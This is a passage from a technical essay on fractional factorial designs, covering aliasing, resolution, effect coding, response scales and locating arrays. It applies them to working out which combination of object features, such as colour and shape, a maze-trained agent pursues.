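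Such a test can still give results that are easy to interpret when main effects dominate. Rocke's lecture describes a floor-wax experiment with five ingredients, eight runs and six yes-or-no or graded judgements. Five of the six judgements each matched the level of a single ingredient exactly. For instance, grease appeared on top of the film whenever one of the emulsifiers was at its high level and never otherwise, so the lecture recommends the low level. The emulsifier shared its column with two interactions between other ingredients, so the eight runs could not rule these out. But a main effect is the simpler explanation, because an interaction alone would mean that grease appeared when two ingredients were both high or both low.

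A tester who suspects one interaction in advance can avoid aliasing it with a main effect. In another of Rocke's examples, a chemist with five variables and eight runs thought one interaction might matter, so he or she did not use its column to set either of the last two variables. For the agent, the generators D = AC and E = BC likewise leave the colour × shape column unused. The defining relation becomes I = ACD = BCE = ABDE, and the only two-way alias of colour × shape is count × size. The number of runs and the resolution stay the same.

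### Six features in sixteen runs

Let the sixth feature, F, be the pattern on the maze floor. The generators E = ABC and F = BCD give the words ABCE and BCDF. B and C cancel in the product, so

I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF

Every word has four letters, which is the ceiling for six features. The table leaves out aliases of four or more features.

| Effect | Aliases of two or three features |
|---|---|
| colour (A) | BCE, DEF |
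| shape (B) | ACE, CDF |
| position (C) | ABE, BDF |
| count (D) | AEF, BCF |
| size (E) | ABC, ADF |
| floor (F) | ADE, BCD |
| colour × shape (AB) | position × size (CE) |
| colour × position (AC) | shape × size (BE) |
| colour × count (AD) | size × floor (EF) |
| colour × size (AE) | shape × position (BC), count × floor (DF) |
| colour × floor (AF) | count × size (DE) |
| shape × count (BD) | position × floor (CF) |
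| shape × floor (BF) | position × count (CD) |

Two more sets contain only three-way interactions. One contains ABD, ACF, BEF and CDE, and the other contains ABF, ACD, BDE and CEF. The last set contains the mean.

Of the six main effects and fifteen two-way interactions, only the main effects are clean. Adding the floor pattern to the five-feature design takes no extra runs, but it reduces the number of clean effects from fifteen to six. For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", the main effects would be estimated correctly, but a further 0.20 could come from either colour × shape or position × size.

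Resolution IV guarantees a full crossing of any three of these features. Twelve of the fifteen possible sets of four features from the six are also fully crossed, with all sixteen combinations present. The other three sets each form a word, so the sixteen runs cover only half of their combinations, each of them twice.

### Why experimenters accept aliases

The usual reasons for accepting these mixtures are three assumptions about which effects are likely to be large.

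Effect sparsity is the assumption that only a few effects are large. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, state it for factors, as the assumption that only a small proportion of the variables under study have a substantial influence. This assumption makes projection useful. They warn that if it fails, a small experiment may not reliably detect the variables that matter.

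Effect hierarchy is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than higher-order ones. Under this assumption, an experimenter can read the estimate for A = BCE = DEF as the main effect of colour.

The classical argument for hierarchy comes from smoothness. If a response changes smoothly with temperature and pressure, a flat surface approximates it well over a small region, and a curved one does so over a larger region. Rocke likens main effects to first derivatives and interactions to higher, mixed derivatives, which tend to matter less over a small region. This argument is weak for an agent in a maze, because yellow and red, or a line and a gem, are not nearby points on a scale that the agent must respond to smoothly. For features like these, Box and Hunter rely instead on some similarity between the responses at the two levels,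 but whether an agent responds to a red line much as it does to a yellow one is what the tester is trying to find out.

Effect heredity is the assumption that two features interact only if both have main effects (the strong form) or at least one does (the weak form). Experimenters use it to choose between two-way interactions that share a column, such as colour × shape and position × size.

Heredity does not always show which of several aliased interactions produced an estimate. In Box and Hunter's experiment with eight variables, one estimate of −4.5 could have come from 1 × 5, 3 × 8, 2 × 6 or 4 × 7. The main effects of variables 2, 4, 6 and 7 were all small (1.2 at most), which counts against 2 × 6 and 4 × 7. But the other two interactions each paired a large main effect with a much smaller one (11.0 and −2.4 for 3 × 8, −1.3 and 7.6 for 1 × 5). Box and Hunter's explanation uses 3 × 8. The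 close agreement between repeated results does not help to decide between 3 × 8 and 1 × 5, because variable 1 had the same level in both runs of every pair.

Woods and Lewis add that strong heredity may fail in practice, particularly in industrial experiments. Box and Hunter say it would usually be too strong to assume in advance that certain interactions are negligible. They say experimenters should instead treat this as a possibility and check it as results come in.

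### Choosing between fractions of equal resolution

Resolution depends only on the shortest word, so two fractions with the same resolution can differ greatly in how many two-way interactions they leave clean. With seven features in 32 runs, the generators F = ABC and G = ADE give words of four, four and six letters, while F = ABC and G = ABDE give words of four, five and five. Both fractions have resolution IV, and all seven main effects are clean in both. But each four-letter word puts six two-way interactions into shared columns. The first fraction has two such words, so 12 of the 21 interactions share columns and nine are clean. The second has only one, so six share columns and 15 are clean.

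Minimum aberration is the standard way to break such ties. The experimenter chooses the fraction with the fewest words of the shortest length. If fractions tie on that count, the experimenter compares the next length, and so on. Beder and Diestelkamp trace the idea to a 1980 paper by Fries and Hunter. *Efficient and Robust Block Designs for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2025) first finds the designs of highest resolution, then uses minimum aberration to choose among them.

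*$Q_B$-Optimal Two-Level Designs* (2025) explains that the criterion assumes a strict form of effect hierarchy, in which lower-order effects matter more than higher-order ones and effects of the same order matter equally. A tester who already suspects that an agent pursues yellow lines would reject the second assumption, because they expect colour × shape to matter more than position × floor.

Chen, Sun and Wu (1993) point out in *A catalogue of two-level and three-level fractional factorial designs with small runs* that minimum-aberration designs do not always meet practical needs best. For six features in sixteen runs, for example, *Fractional Factorial Experiments at Two Levels* lists a resolution III alternative to the quarter-fraction above, with E = AB and F = ACD (I = ABE = ACDF = BCDEF). It has nine clean effects instead of six: the main effects of C, D and F, and the interactions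 BC, BD, BF, CE, DE and EF.

The letters are only labels, so the tester could assign shape to B and colour to C, which would make the colour-shape interaction clean. But the main effect of shape would then share its column with the interaction AE. Every clean interaction in this design includes B or E, and neither has a clean main effect, so the tester would have to decide whether a clean estimate of the suspected interaction is worth an ambiguous main effect for one of its two features.

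## What does a conjunctive goal look like as main effects and interactions?

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how large the interaction would be compared with the main effects. For a conjunctive goal, the tester can calculate their relative sizes before running any tests.

Take an ideal agent that always goes to yellow lines and never goes to anything else. The expression (1 + A)/2 equals 1 when the object is yellow and 0 when it is red, and (1 + B)/2 equals 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. Their product is 1 only for a yellow line, so it gives the agent's response:

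response = (1 + A)/2 × (1 + B)/2 = 1/4 + A/4 + B/4 + AB/4

The two main effects and the interaction all have the coefficient 1/4. If the goal also requires the corner, the response gains a factor of (1 + C)/2:

response = (1 + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC)/8

The same thing happens for a goal that requires any m features, x₁ to xₘ. Multiplying out means choosing either 1 or xᵢ from each factor, which produces every possible product of the features exactly once:

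response = (1 + x₁)/2 × … × (1 + xₘ)/2 = 2^(−m) × (sum of all products of the m features, including 1)

So every main effect and every interaction among the required features has the same coefficient, 2^(−m). O'Donnell shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that every function of ±1 variables can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct variables, so no other set of coefficients on ±1 columns describes this agent.

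A real agent misses some yellow lines and steps on some other objects by accident. If it goes to the object in 90% of episodes when all the required features are present and in 10% otherwise, its response is 0.10 plus 0.80 times the product. For "colour and shape", b₀ is then 0.10 + 0.80/4 = 0.30 and the other three coefficients are each 0.80/4 = 0.20, as in the half-fraction examples.

| Features the goal requires | Non-zero effects | Coefficient of each, ideal agent | Coefficient of each, rates 0.90 and 0.10 | Share of variation from main effects |
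|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 1/8 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 4 | 15 | 1/16 | 0.05 | 27% |

The last column uses another of O'Donnell's results, that the variance of the responses over all combinations is the sum of the squares of every coefficient except the mean. With four required features, nearly three quarters of the variation comes from interactions.

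Each extra feature also halves the coefficients while their standard error stays the same, so the tester needs four times as many episodes to estimate them with the same relative precision.

### Hierarchy fails, but heredity holds

A conjunction violates effect hierarchy because its main effects and interactions are all equal. A tester therefore cannot assume that an alias is small just because it is an interaction.

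Some analysis methods build in hierarchy. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (Yu and Joseph, 2024) starts from a regression that penalises each effect separately, with penalties chosen to respect hierarchy and heredity. These penalties are sensible for most industrial data, but for a conjunctive agent they would tend to shrink the interaction more than the equally large main effects.

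How sparse a conjunctive goal is depends on whether the tester counts effects or features. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes Lim and Hastie's distinction between the number of non-zero coefficients in a model and the number of raw features it uses. A goal that requires four features has 15 non-zero effects but involves only four features.

A conjunctive goal satisfies strong effect heredity, because every interaction in its expansion comes with the main effects of all its features. Heredity also holds for any agent that never becomes less likely to go to an object when the object gains a training feature, which is true of many agents. Changing red to yellow raises such an agent's response by 2(b_A + b_AB) for a line and by 2(b_A − b_AB) for a gem. Neither change can be negative, so the interaction cannot be larger in size than the main effect of colour. The same argument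 applies to shape, so a non-zero interaction requires both main effects to be non-zero. A conjunction has the largest interaction that its main effects allow.

*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* cites the statistician David Cox's looser argument that large main effects are more likely than small ones to lead to significant interactions.

The guarantee fails if a feature sometimes repels the agent. An agent that went to yellow lines and red gems, but not to red lines or yellow gems, would have the response 1/2 + AB/2, which has an interaction but no main effects.

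### Single-feature, additive and either-or goals

The table compares the ideal conjunctive agent with three others. The additive agent always goes to a yellow line, goes half the time to an object with only one of those two features, and never goes to a red gem.

| Goal | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line | Red gem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 + A/2 |
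| additive | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 + A/4 + B/4 |
| colour and shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 + A/4 + B/4 + AB/4 |
| colour or shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 + A/4 + B/4 − AB/4 |

The last three agents have identical main effects. Apart from the mean, the conjunction and the either-or goal differ only in the sign of AB. The two goals are similar because the either-or agent ignores an object only when yellow and line are both missing, a condition that is itself a conjunction.

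Most real agents will fall between these cases. The agent in the first worked example was closer to additive than to conjunctive, because its interaction was at most a third the size of either main effect.

The mean and main effects together sometimes rule out an additive goal. The conjunctive agent has a mean of 0.30 and main effects of 0.20, so an additive agent with the same values would have to respond to a red gem at a rate of −0.10, which is impossible. This check works only if the higher rate is more than five times the lower one. When accidental contact is about 20%, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, the check can never succeed, and the tester needs to estimate the interaction itself.

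The sign of that estimate depends on which levels the tester labels +. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) expands the same conjunction with −1 for a feature that is present, so both main effects become −1/4 while the interaction stays at +1/4. Relabelling only one feature would reverse the signs of its main effect and the interaction. The product of the signs of the two main effects and the interaction is the same under any relabelling, and it is positive for a conjunction and negative for an either-or goal.

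With three features, an either-or goal has negative two-way interactions but a positive three-way interaction:

response = (7 + A + B + C − AB − AC − BC + ABC)/8

An agent that wants at least two of the three features is harder to recognise. O'Donnell expands this rule, the majority function, with outputs of ±1. On a scale from 0 to 1, it becomes

response = 1/2 + A/4 + B/4 + C/4 − ABC/4

All the two-way interactions are zero, yet the agent is far from additive. An experimenter who estimated every main effect and two-way interaction perfectly, but assumed the three-way interaction was negligible, would wrongly conclude that the agent was additive.

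### The same conjunction in 0/1 coding

These verdicts on hierarchy and heredity depend on the ±1 coding. Let a be 1 for yellow and 0 for red, and let b be 1 for a line and 0 for a gem. Then a = (1 + A)/2 and b = (1 + B)/2, so the ideal agent's response is simply

response = ab

The conjunction is now a single interaction with no main effects, which violates both hierarchy and heredity.

The agent has not changed, but "main effect" has a new meaning. Statisticians call this coding the baseline parameterisation. Banerjee and Mukerjee (2007), in *Optimal Factorial Designs for cDNA Microarray Experiments*, define a main effect under it as the change when one factor leaves its baseline level and all the others stay at theirs. With a red gem as the baseline and rates of 0.90 and 0.10, the main effect of colour compares a yellow gem with a red gem:

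0.10 − 0.10 = 0

The interaction is

0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.80

In the ±1 coding, the main effect of colour is instead its effect averaged over lines and gems. The baseline version is the effect of colour among gems alone, which Woods and Lewis call a conditional main effect.

Zhou and Gilmour (2024), in *Q_B-Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization*, derive a matrix that converts one set of estimates into the other. For two features it gives:

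- baseline response = b₀ − b_A − b_B + b_AB
- main effect of colour = 2(b_A − b_AB)
- main effect of shape = 2(b_B − b_AB)
- interaction = 4b_AB

A conjunction's baseline main effects are zero because its ±1 coefficients are equal. Zhou and Gilmour also show that if all ±1 effects of some order and above are zero, the baseline effects of those orders are zero too. An agent that is additive in the ±1 coding is therefore also additive in the baseline coding.

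Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, point out that in a model with two-way interactions, moving the zero point of a variable can make a main effect positive, negative or zero, while the interactions keep their signs. They propose calling a variable important if its main effect or any of its interactions is non-zero. By this definition, colour is important to the conjunctive agent in either coding, and strong heredity is always true. But heredity then no longer helps a tester choose between aliases, because a zero main effect would not count against an interaction.

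### When each coding is natural

Banerjee and Mukerjee recommend the baseline coding when every factor has a clear null or control level, such as the absence of a toxin or the dose of fertiliser that farmers currently use. If a factor such as gender has no natural baseline, they advise using the orthogonal (±1) coding, because the baseline coding would single out one level arbitrarily. Zhou and Gilmour cite Mukerjee and Tang (2012), who argue that the baseline coding arises naturally in many practical situations.

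For the maze agent, "absent" is a natural baseline for only some factors. An object outside the corner lacks the corner position, but a red object still has a colour and a gem still has a shape. The training combination is a more natural baseline because it resembles the current settings in Banerjee and Mukerjee's examples. With a yellow line as the baseline, let a′ be 1 if the tester changes the colour and b′ be 1 if the tester changes the shape.

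| Goal | Baseline: red gem | Baseline: yellow line |
|---|---|---|
| colour only | a | 1 − a′ |
| additive | a/2 + b/2 | 1 − a′/2 − b′/2 |
| colour and shape | ab | 1 − a′ − b′ + a′b′ |
| colour or shape | a + b − ab | 1 − a′b′ |

When effects are measured from the training baseline, the either-or goal has an interaction but no main effects, so changing one feature at a time had no effect on the agent that goes to anything yellow or any line.

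The choice of coding should depend on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know what happens when an agent leaves its training conditions has a reason to use the training baseline, while the ±1 coding suits one who wants to know how much a feature matters across all the test environments. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* uses 0/1 coding because it studies what happens when features are added, whereas the ±1 coding treats adding and removing them alike.

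Mukerjee and Huda (2014) point out in *Approximate Theory-Aided Robust Efficient Factorial Fractions under Baseline Parametrization* that the columns of the baseline coding are not orthogonal. Its estimates can also be less precise because they can use far fewer of the runs. Suppose the tester runs all sixteen combinations of four features, with 100 episodes each, on the agent that pursues "colour and shape". The baseline interaction of colour and shape uses only the four runs in which position and count are at their baselines, so its standard error is 0.06. Four times the ±1 coefficient estimates the same 0.80 from all sixteen runs, with a standard error of 0.03.

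*SPEX* (2025), which explains the outputs of language models through interactions between parts of the input, uses the ±1 form partly because the 0/1 form can amplify noise. It then derives the "and" interactions from the fitted function. A tester could do the same, but would gain precision only by dropping negligible coefficients before converting. Converting all sixteen would reproduce the noisier 0/1 estimates. Recoding also doesn't separate aliases, because it adds no runs.

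### Interactions that depend on the response scale

An interaction can also come from the scale on which the tester measures the response. If the response is p, the odds of going to the object are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Suppose yellow and being a line each multiply the odds by 11. Their effects then add on the log-odds scale, with no interaction.

| Object | Odds | Response |
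|---|---|---|
| red gem | 1/99 | 0.01 |
| yellow gem | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| red line | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| yellow line | 11/9 | 0.55 |

On the probability scale, the coefficients are

b_A = b_B = (0.55 + 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.01)/4 = 0.135

b_AB = (0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01)/4 = 0.09

The interaction is two thirds the size of each main effect, so a tester could easily mistake this agent for one with an imperfect conjunctive goal. If the odds for a red gem were 9/11 instead, the same rule would give responses of 0.45, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99. The main effects would still be 0.135, but the interaction would be −0.09, as if the agent had an either-or goal.

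This kind of interaction arises purely from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which concerns models of how social networks change, calls it "mechanical" and uses "conceptual" for an interaction that is present in the preferences themselves.

In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In a simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), for example, the interaction is significant in a regression of the outcome but not in a regression of its logarithm.

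Real data do not always settle which scale to use. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. The data were consistent with additive effects, which would have given 30.9 for both together, but not with multiplicative effects, which would have given 221.3. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) finds no departure from multiplicative effects in another set of smoking and asbestos data. It advises choosing the scale that matches the hypothesised form of interaction.

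An exact conjunction avoids this difficulty because no strictly increasing transformation can remove its interaction. The agent that pursues "colour and shape" has only two response rates, 0.90 and 0.10. After any such transformation, yellow still makes a difference for lines but not for gems. The main effects and the interaction also remain equal to each other, and in log-odds each is about 1.10.

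The tester should therefore check whether yellow changes how often the agent goes to gems. It raises the log-odds agent's response from 0.01 to 0.10. Accidental contact makes this effect harder to detect. If the agent steps on the object by accident in 20% of the episodes when it would otherwise have missed it, the two responses become 0.21 and 0.28. The difference is then about 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points at 100 episodes per run and 2 points at 1,000.

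## Which aliases are tolerable when the goal may be a conjunction?

An exact conjunction splits the runs into those where the agent goes to the object and those where it does not. This split is the same under every coding and scale, so the tester can work with it directly. For each goal the agent might have, the tester lists the runs in which that goal would bring it to the object. A fraction separates two goals if their lists differ in at least one run. An alias is tolerable if the fraction still separates the goals that the tester suspects.

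The definitions and the core of one proof below come from the software-testing literature. The tables of patterns, the sign rule and the examples of rival goals are derived here from the lists of runs.

### The same problem in software testing

A program may fail only when two or more settings occur together, and the tester must work out from the failed tests which combination is at fault. This is the same problem as finding a conjunctive goal, with "the program fails" in place of "the agent goes to the object". Software testers call such a combination an interaction, so in their papers the word means something like "yellow and a line", not a coefficient. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) gives the condition for locating a single faulty combination: any two combinations must appear in different sets of tests.

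*Optimum mixed level detecting arrays* (Shi, Tang and Yin, 2014) gives an example of testing an email system's copy function. The function has one setting with two values and three settings with three values each, which makes 54 possible tests and 45 pairs of values. The design uses 18 tests. In one possible outcome, three tests fail, and they are the only three that copy the current message from one type of client program. If a single pair of values is at fault, it must be the current message and that client type.

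The tester treats a combination as a possible cause of failure if it appears in at least one failed test and in no passed test. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) uses this procedure and describes a case where no set of tests can identify the faulty combination. An online shop accepts gift cards only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. If gift-card orders fail, the fault could lie in combining a gift card with a domestic address or with same-day delivery. Every valid gift-card order includes both combinations, so no valid test can separate them.

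An agent's response is a noisy share of episodes, not a pass or fail as in software testing. The noise matters little for an agent with rates of 0.90 and 0.10. With 100 episodes per run, the standard error is 0.03, so a cut-off at 0.50 is about 13 standard errors from either rate. The tables below therefore use 1 and 0 in place of these rates.

### Three features: two halves of equal resolution

Both halves of the colour-by-shape-by-position design have resolution III. The table shows how each ideal agent responds in the four runs of each half, with signs in the order colour, shape, position.

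| Goal | Principal half: +++, +−−, −+−, −−+ | Complementary half: −−−, ++−, +−+, −++ |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| shape | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| position | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| colour and shape | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| colour and position | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| shape and position | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| all three | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| colour or shape | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
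| colour or position | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| shape or position | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| any of the three | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| at least two of the three | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| additive, equal weights | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The principal half cannot distinguish the four conjunctions of two or more features, because anything in it that has two of the features also has the third. Every yellow line, for example, is also in the corner. The complementary half gives each of the seven conjunctions, counting single features, its own pattern.

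Box and Hunter's picture of the eight runs as the vertices of a cube shows why. A goal that requires two features is satisfied at both ends of one edge, and the three such edges meet at the training combination. Each half of the design contains one end of every edge. For these three edges, the principal half contains only the training combination, while the complementary half contains the three separate vertices at their other ends.

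The complementary half contains no yellow line in the corner, so an agent that requires all three features never goes to the object and looks like an agent that pursues nothing. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (2019) states the general condition for identifying a faulty combination when there may be none: the tests must separate the combinations and include each of them at least once. Adding the training combination meets this condition, so five runs separate all seven conjunctions from one another and from no goal at all.

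The added run also corrects an error from the usual arithmetic in the complementary half, where the agent that pursues "colour and shape" seems to avoid the corner, with a coefficient of −0.20. The actual response in the training combination is 0.90. It would be 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.50 if the three main effects were real and there were no interactions, and 0.10 if the agent wanted only yellow lines outside the corner.

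Five runs are fewer than a known bound from software testing would require. Shi and colleagues prove that a detecting array, a set of tests that can identify up to d faulty combinations of t settings with v values each, needs at least (d + 1)vᵗ tests. Identifying one faulty pair of two-level features therefore takes at least 2 × 2² = 8 tests, which with three features means testing every combination. But their bound allows for combinations of any values, including "red and a gem". An agent that reliably reaches the training object cannot have a conjunctive goal that requires a value that object lacks, so the tester has fewer candidates to separate.

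### Either-or and additive goals in the same runs

The reverse is true of either-or goals: the principal half separates the three that involve two features, while the complementary half merges them. An either-or agent ignores an object only when it has none of the features the agent likes. For each goal, these objects lie along one edge of the cube, and the three edges meet at the opposite vertex, the red gem elsewhere, which is in the complementary half. So two fractions with the same resolution and alias sets can suit opposite kinds of goal.

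The equal-weight additive agent goes to the object in a third of episodes for each training feature present. In the principal half, it therefore produces one high response and three equal lower ones, as a conjunctive agent would. A tester who assumes that the lower responses are accidental contact could mistake one agent for the other. If the high response is h and the other three are l, an additive agent would respond to a red gem elsewhere at a rate of (3l − h)/2, which can't be negative, so h must be at most 3l. With h = 0.90 and l = 0.30, for example, the agent could have a conjunctive goal and a high rate of accidental contact, or it could add 0.30 for each feature.

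The complementary half avoids this confusion because it includes the red gem outside the corner, and so directly measures how often the agent reaches an object with none of the training features. A conjunctive agent that pursues "colour and shape" reaches that object, the yellow gem in the corner and the red line in the corner at the same low rate, whereas an additive agent does not.

The case for the complementary half is stronger still if gaining a training feature never makes an object less likely to attract the agent. Suppose the five runs give the pattern for "colour and shape". The yellow gem in the corner gets a low response, so the yellow gem elsewhere must get one too, and the same reasoning gives low responses for the other two runs that the tester left out. The five responses then rule out every other goal, not just every other conjunction. In the principal half, the pattern 1,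 0, 0, 0 leaves the response unknown for all three objects with exactly two training features, so eight different goals fit.

Design software may leave the choice of half to the user. According to *specifying generators*, a help page from the engineering-software company ReliaSoft, the program selects generators that maximise resolution, and the user can change the sign of each one. The tester should also check how the software codes the levels, because if the training value is −1 instead of +1, the half that excludes the training combination is the one with I = ABC. Reversing all the labels has no effect for words with an even number of letters.

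### Four features: all fifteen conjunctions in nine runs

With count included, the two half-fractions defined by the four-letter word each have eight runs and resolution IV. The table lists the runs in which each conjunctive agent goes to the object. Signs are in the order colour, shape, position, count.

| Goal requires | I = ABCD | I = −ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| A | ++++, ++−−, +−+−, +−−+ | +++−, ++−+, +−++, +−−− |
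| B | ++++, ++−−, −++−, −+−+ | +++−, ++−+, −+++, −+−− |
| C | ++++, +−+−, −++−, −−++ | +++−, +−++, −+++, −−+− |
| D | ++++, +−−+, −+−+, −−++ | ++−+, +−++, −+++, −−−+ |
| A and B | ++++, ++−− | +++−, ++−+ |
| A and C | ++++, +−+− | +++−, +−++ |
| A and D | ++++, +−−+ | ++−+, +−++ |
| B and C | ++++, −++− | +++−, −+++ |
| B and D | ++++, −+−+ | ++−+, −+++ |
| C and D | ++++, −−++ | +−++, −+++ |
| A, B and C | ++++ | +++− |
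| A, B and D | ++++ | ++−+ |
| A, C and D | ++++ | +−++ |
| B, C and D | ++++ | −+++ |
| all four | ++++ | none |

The half with I = ABCD aliases the two-way interactions with one another, but it still separates all six pairs of features because the main effects show which pair the goal requires. In this half, main effects are aliased only with three-way interactions, which are zero for any goal that requires just two features.

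The same half also cannot distinguish the four triples from one another or from the goal that requires all four features. For example, if colour, shape and position are all at +, the rule D = ABC puts count at + too. For an agent that requires colour, shape and position, with a rate of 0.90 when all three are at + and 0.10 otherwise, all seven estimates are 0.10, including a false main effect of count.

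The half with I = −ABCD gives all fifteen conjunctions different lists. The list for the goal that requires all four features is empty, so the tester again adds the training combination, making nine runs. To distinguish only exact conjunctions, the training combination and the four runs that change a single feature would be enough. Lecture notes from Auburn University label each run in this half by its high-level factors: a, b, c, abc, d, abd, acd and bcd.

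The remaining runs help exclude more complicated goals. Suppose one agent wants yellow objects, and another wants yellow objects that have at least one other training feature. With I = ABCD, both agents go to the object in the same four runs. With I = −ABCD, the run with three copies of a yellow gem elsewhere (+−−−) distinguishes them, because only the first agent goes to the gems.

Suppose the results of the nine runs match "colour and shape", and gaining a training feature never makes an object less attractive to the agent. The agent could still be pursuing only yellow lines that are in the corner or alone, because none of the nine runs has a yellow line that is neither. The half-fraction I = ABCD includes that run, but four goals in total fit its results. One is to pursue all yellow lines and also yellow gems that are alone in the corner, since no run in that half has such a gem.

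Both halves use eight runs, the minimum that Shi and colleagues prove is needed to detect any single pair of values. Shi and colleagues also note that no detecting array exists when the number of faulty combinations allowed for is as large as the smallest number of levels. With two-level features, therefore, no test is guaranteed to identify two combinations of arbitrary values. This is because an agent that goes to yellow objects both in the corner and elsewhere goes to all yellow objects, so no test can show whether it has a separate interest in yellow lines.

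Two conjunctions of training values are often easier to find. An agent that wants either a yellow line or a single object in the corner goes in three runs of the half with I = ABCD: ++++, ++−− and −−++. The procedure that Jin and colleagues describe keeps only the pairs "colour and shape" and "position and count". But a tester who assumes that there is only one conjunction can blame the wrong combination. Jin and colleagues give an example in which two faulty combinations cause the same three tests to fail as a different, single combination would.

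### How resolution limits the conjunctions that merge

The results for three and four features follow a general rule. A fraction of resolution R separates any conjunction of at most R − 2 features from every other conjunction, regardless of the generators' signs.

The proof uses projection, the property that a fraction of resolution R contains every combination of any R − 1 features. Let S be the set of features that one goal requires, with at most R − 2 members, and let T be the set, of any size, that another goal requires. There are two cases.

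- T includes a feature j that is not in S. Together, S and j make at most R − 1 features, so some run has all of S at + and j at −. The agent that requires S goes to the object in that run, and the agent that requires T does not.
- T includes no such feature. T is then a smaller set inside S, so S includes a feature j that is not in T. T and j make at most R − 2 features, so some run has all of T at + and j at −. The agent that requires T goes, and the agent that requires S does not.

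Changing the sign of a generator changes which runs are in the fraction, but the fraction still contains every combination of any R − 1 features, so the proof holds for all signs.

The first case closely follows a theorem by Jin and colleagues. They prove that if a set of tests includes every valid combination of t + d settings, it can identify up to d faulty combinations of at most t settings each. Their proof takes one combination and adds, for each rival, a setting that rules that rival out. With d = 1 and t = R − 2, the theorem gives the rule for two conjunctions of at most R − 2 features each when neither contains the other. The second case and the extension to rivals of any size are derived here.

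| Resolution | Conjunctions separated from all others, with any signs | If no word of the shortest length has a positive sign |
|---|---|---|
| III | one feature | up to two features |
| IV | up to two features | up to three features |
| V | up to three features | up to four features |

The last column comes from extending the argument to a set S of exactly R − 1 features. The second case still works, because T and j make at most R − 1 features. In the first case, S and j now make R features. If they do not form a word, every combination of them is present and the fraction separates the two goals. If they form a word with a negative sign, setting all of S to + forces j to −, which also separates the goals. If they form a word with a positive sign, setting all of S to + forces j to +, so the fraction cannot separate the goal that requires S from the goal that requires S and j.

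A tester who suspects a conjunction can therefore add one more feature by making the shortest words negative. The only extra run needed is the training combination, which the fraction no longer contains.

### Five features in eight runs

Signs are especially useful in a quarter-fraction, where the resolution is low. The generators D = AB and E = AC give I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, in which no two-way interaction is clean. Reversing both signs gives D = −AB and E = −AC, so that

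I = −ABD = −ACE = BCDE

The word BCDE stays positive because it is the product of two negative words. In both designs, the levels of colour, shape and position determine those of the other two factors, so the table identifies each run by its first three signs.

| Goal requires | D = AB, E = AC | D = −AB, E = −AC |
|---|---|---|
| colour and shape (AB) | +++, ++− | +++, ++− |
| colour and count (AD) | +++, ++− | +−+, +−− |
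| shape and count (BD) | +++, ++− | −++, −+− |
| colour and position (AC) | +++, +−+ | +++, +−+ |
| colour and size (AE) | +++, +−+ | ++−, +−− |
| position and size (CE) | +++, +−+ | −++, −−+ |
| shape and position (BC) | +++, −++ | +++, −++ |
| shape and size (BE) | +++, −+− | −++, ++− |
| position and count (CD) | +++, −−+ | −++, +−+ |
| count and size (DE) | +++, −−− | −++, +−− |

The quarter fraction with positive signs merges AB, AD and BD into one group and AC, AE and CE into another. Using negative signs instead separates all ten pairs in the same number of runs.

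The aliasing remains in the second design. For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", the usual estimate of the main effect of count is −0.20, which is as wrong as the +0.20 in the first design. But no conjunction of training features has a negative main effect, so the tester can tell from the negative estimate that an interaction is involved, whereas the positive estimate looks like an ordinary preference for single objects.

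Eight runs are too few to distinguish all the goals that require three or more features, with either choice of signs. In the second design, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE and BCDE cannot be told apart because they all bring the agent to the object in the same single run. Seven other goals (ABD, ACE, every set of four that includes colour, and all five features) never bring the agent to the object. Adding a run with the training combination distinguishes these seven from having no goal, but not from one another.

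*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (Wu, 2017) illustrates regular fractions with a quarter of a six-factor factorial design, I = 125 = 1346 = 23456. If the factors were features of a maze, the positive word 125 would make the goals "1 and 2", "1 and 5" and "2 and 5" indistinguishable. Setting 5 = −12 instead would leave no positive three-letter word, so all fifteen two-feature goals could be told apart.

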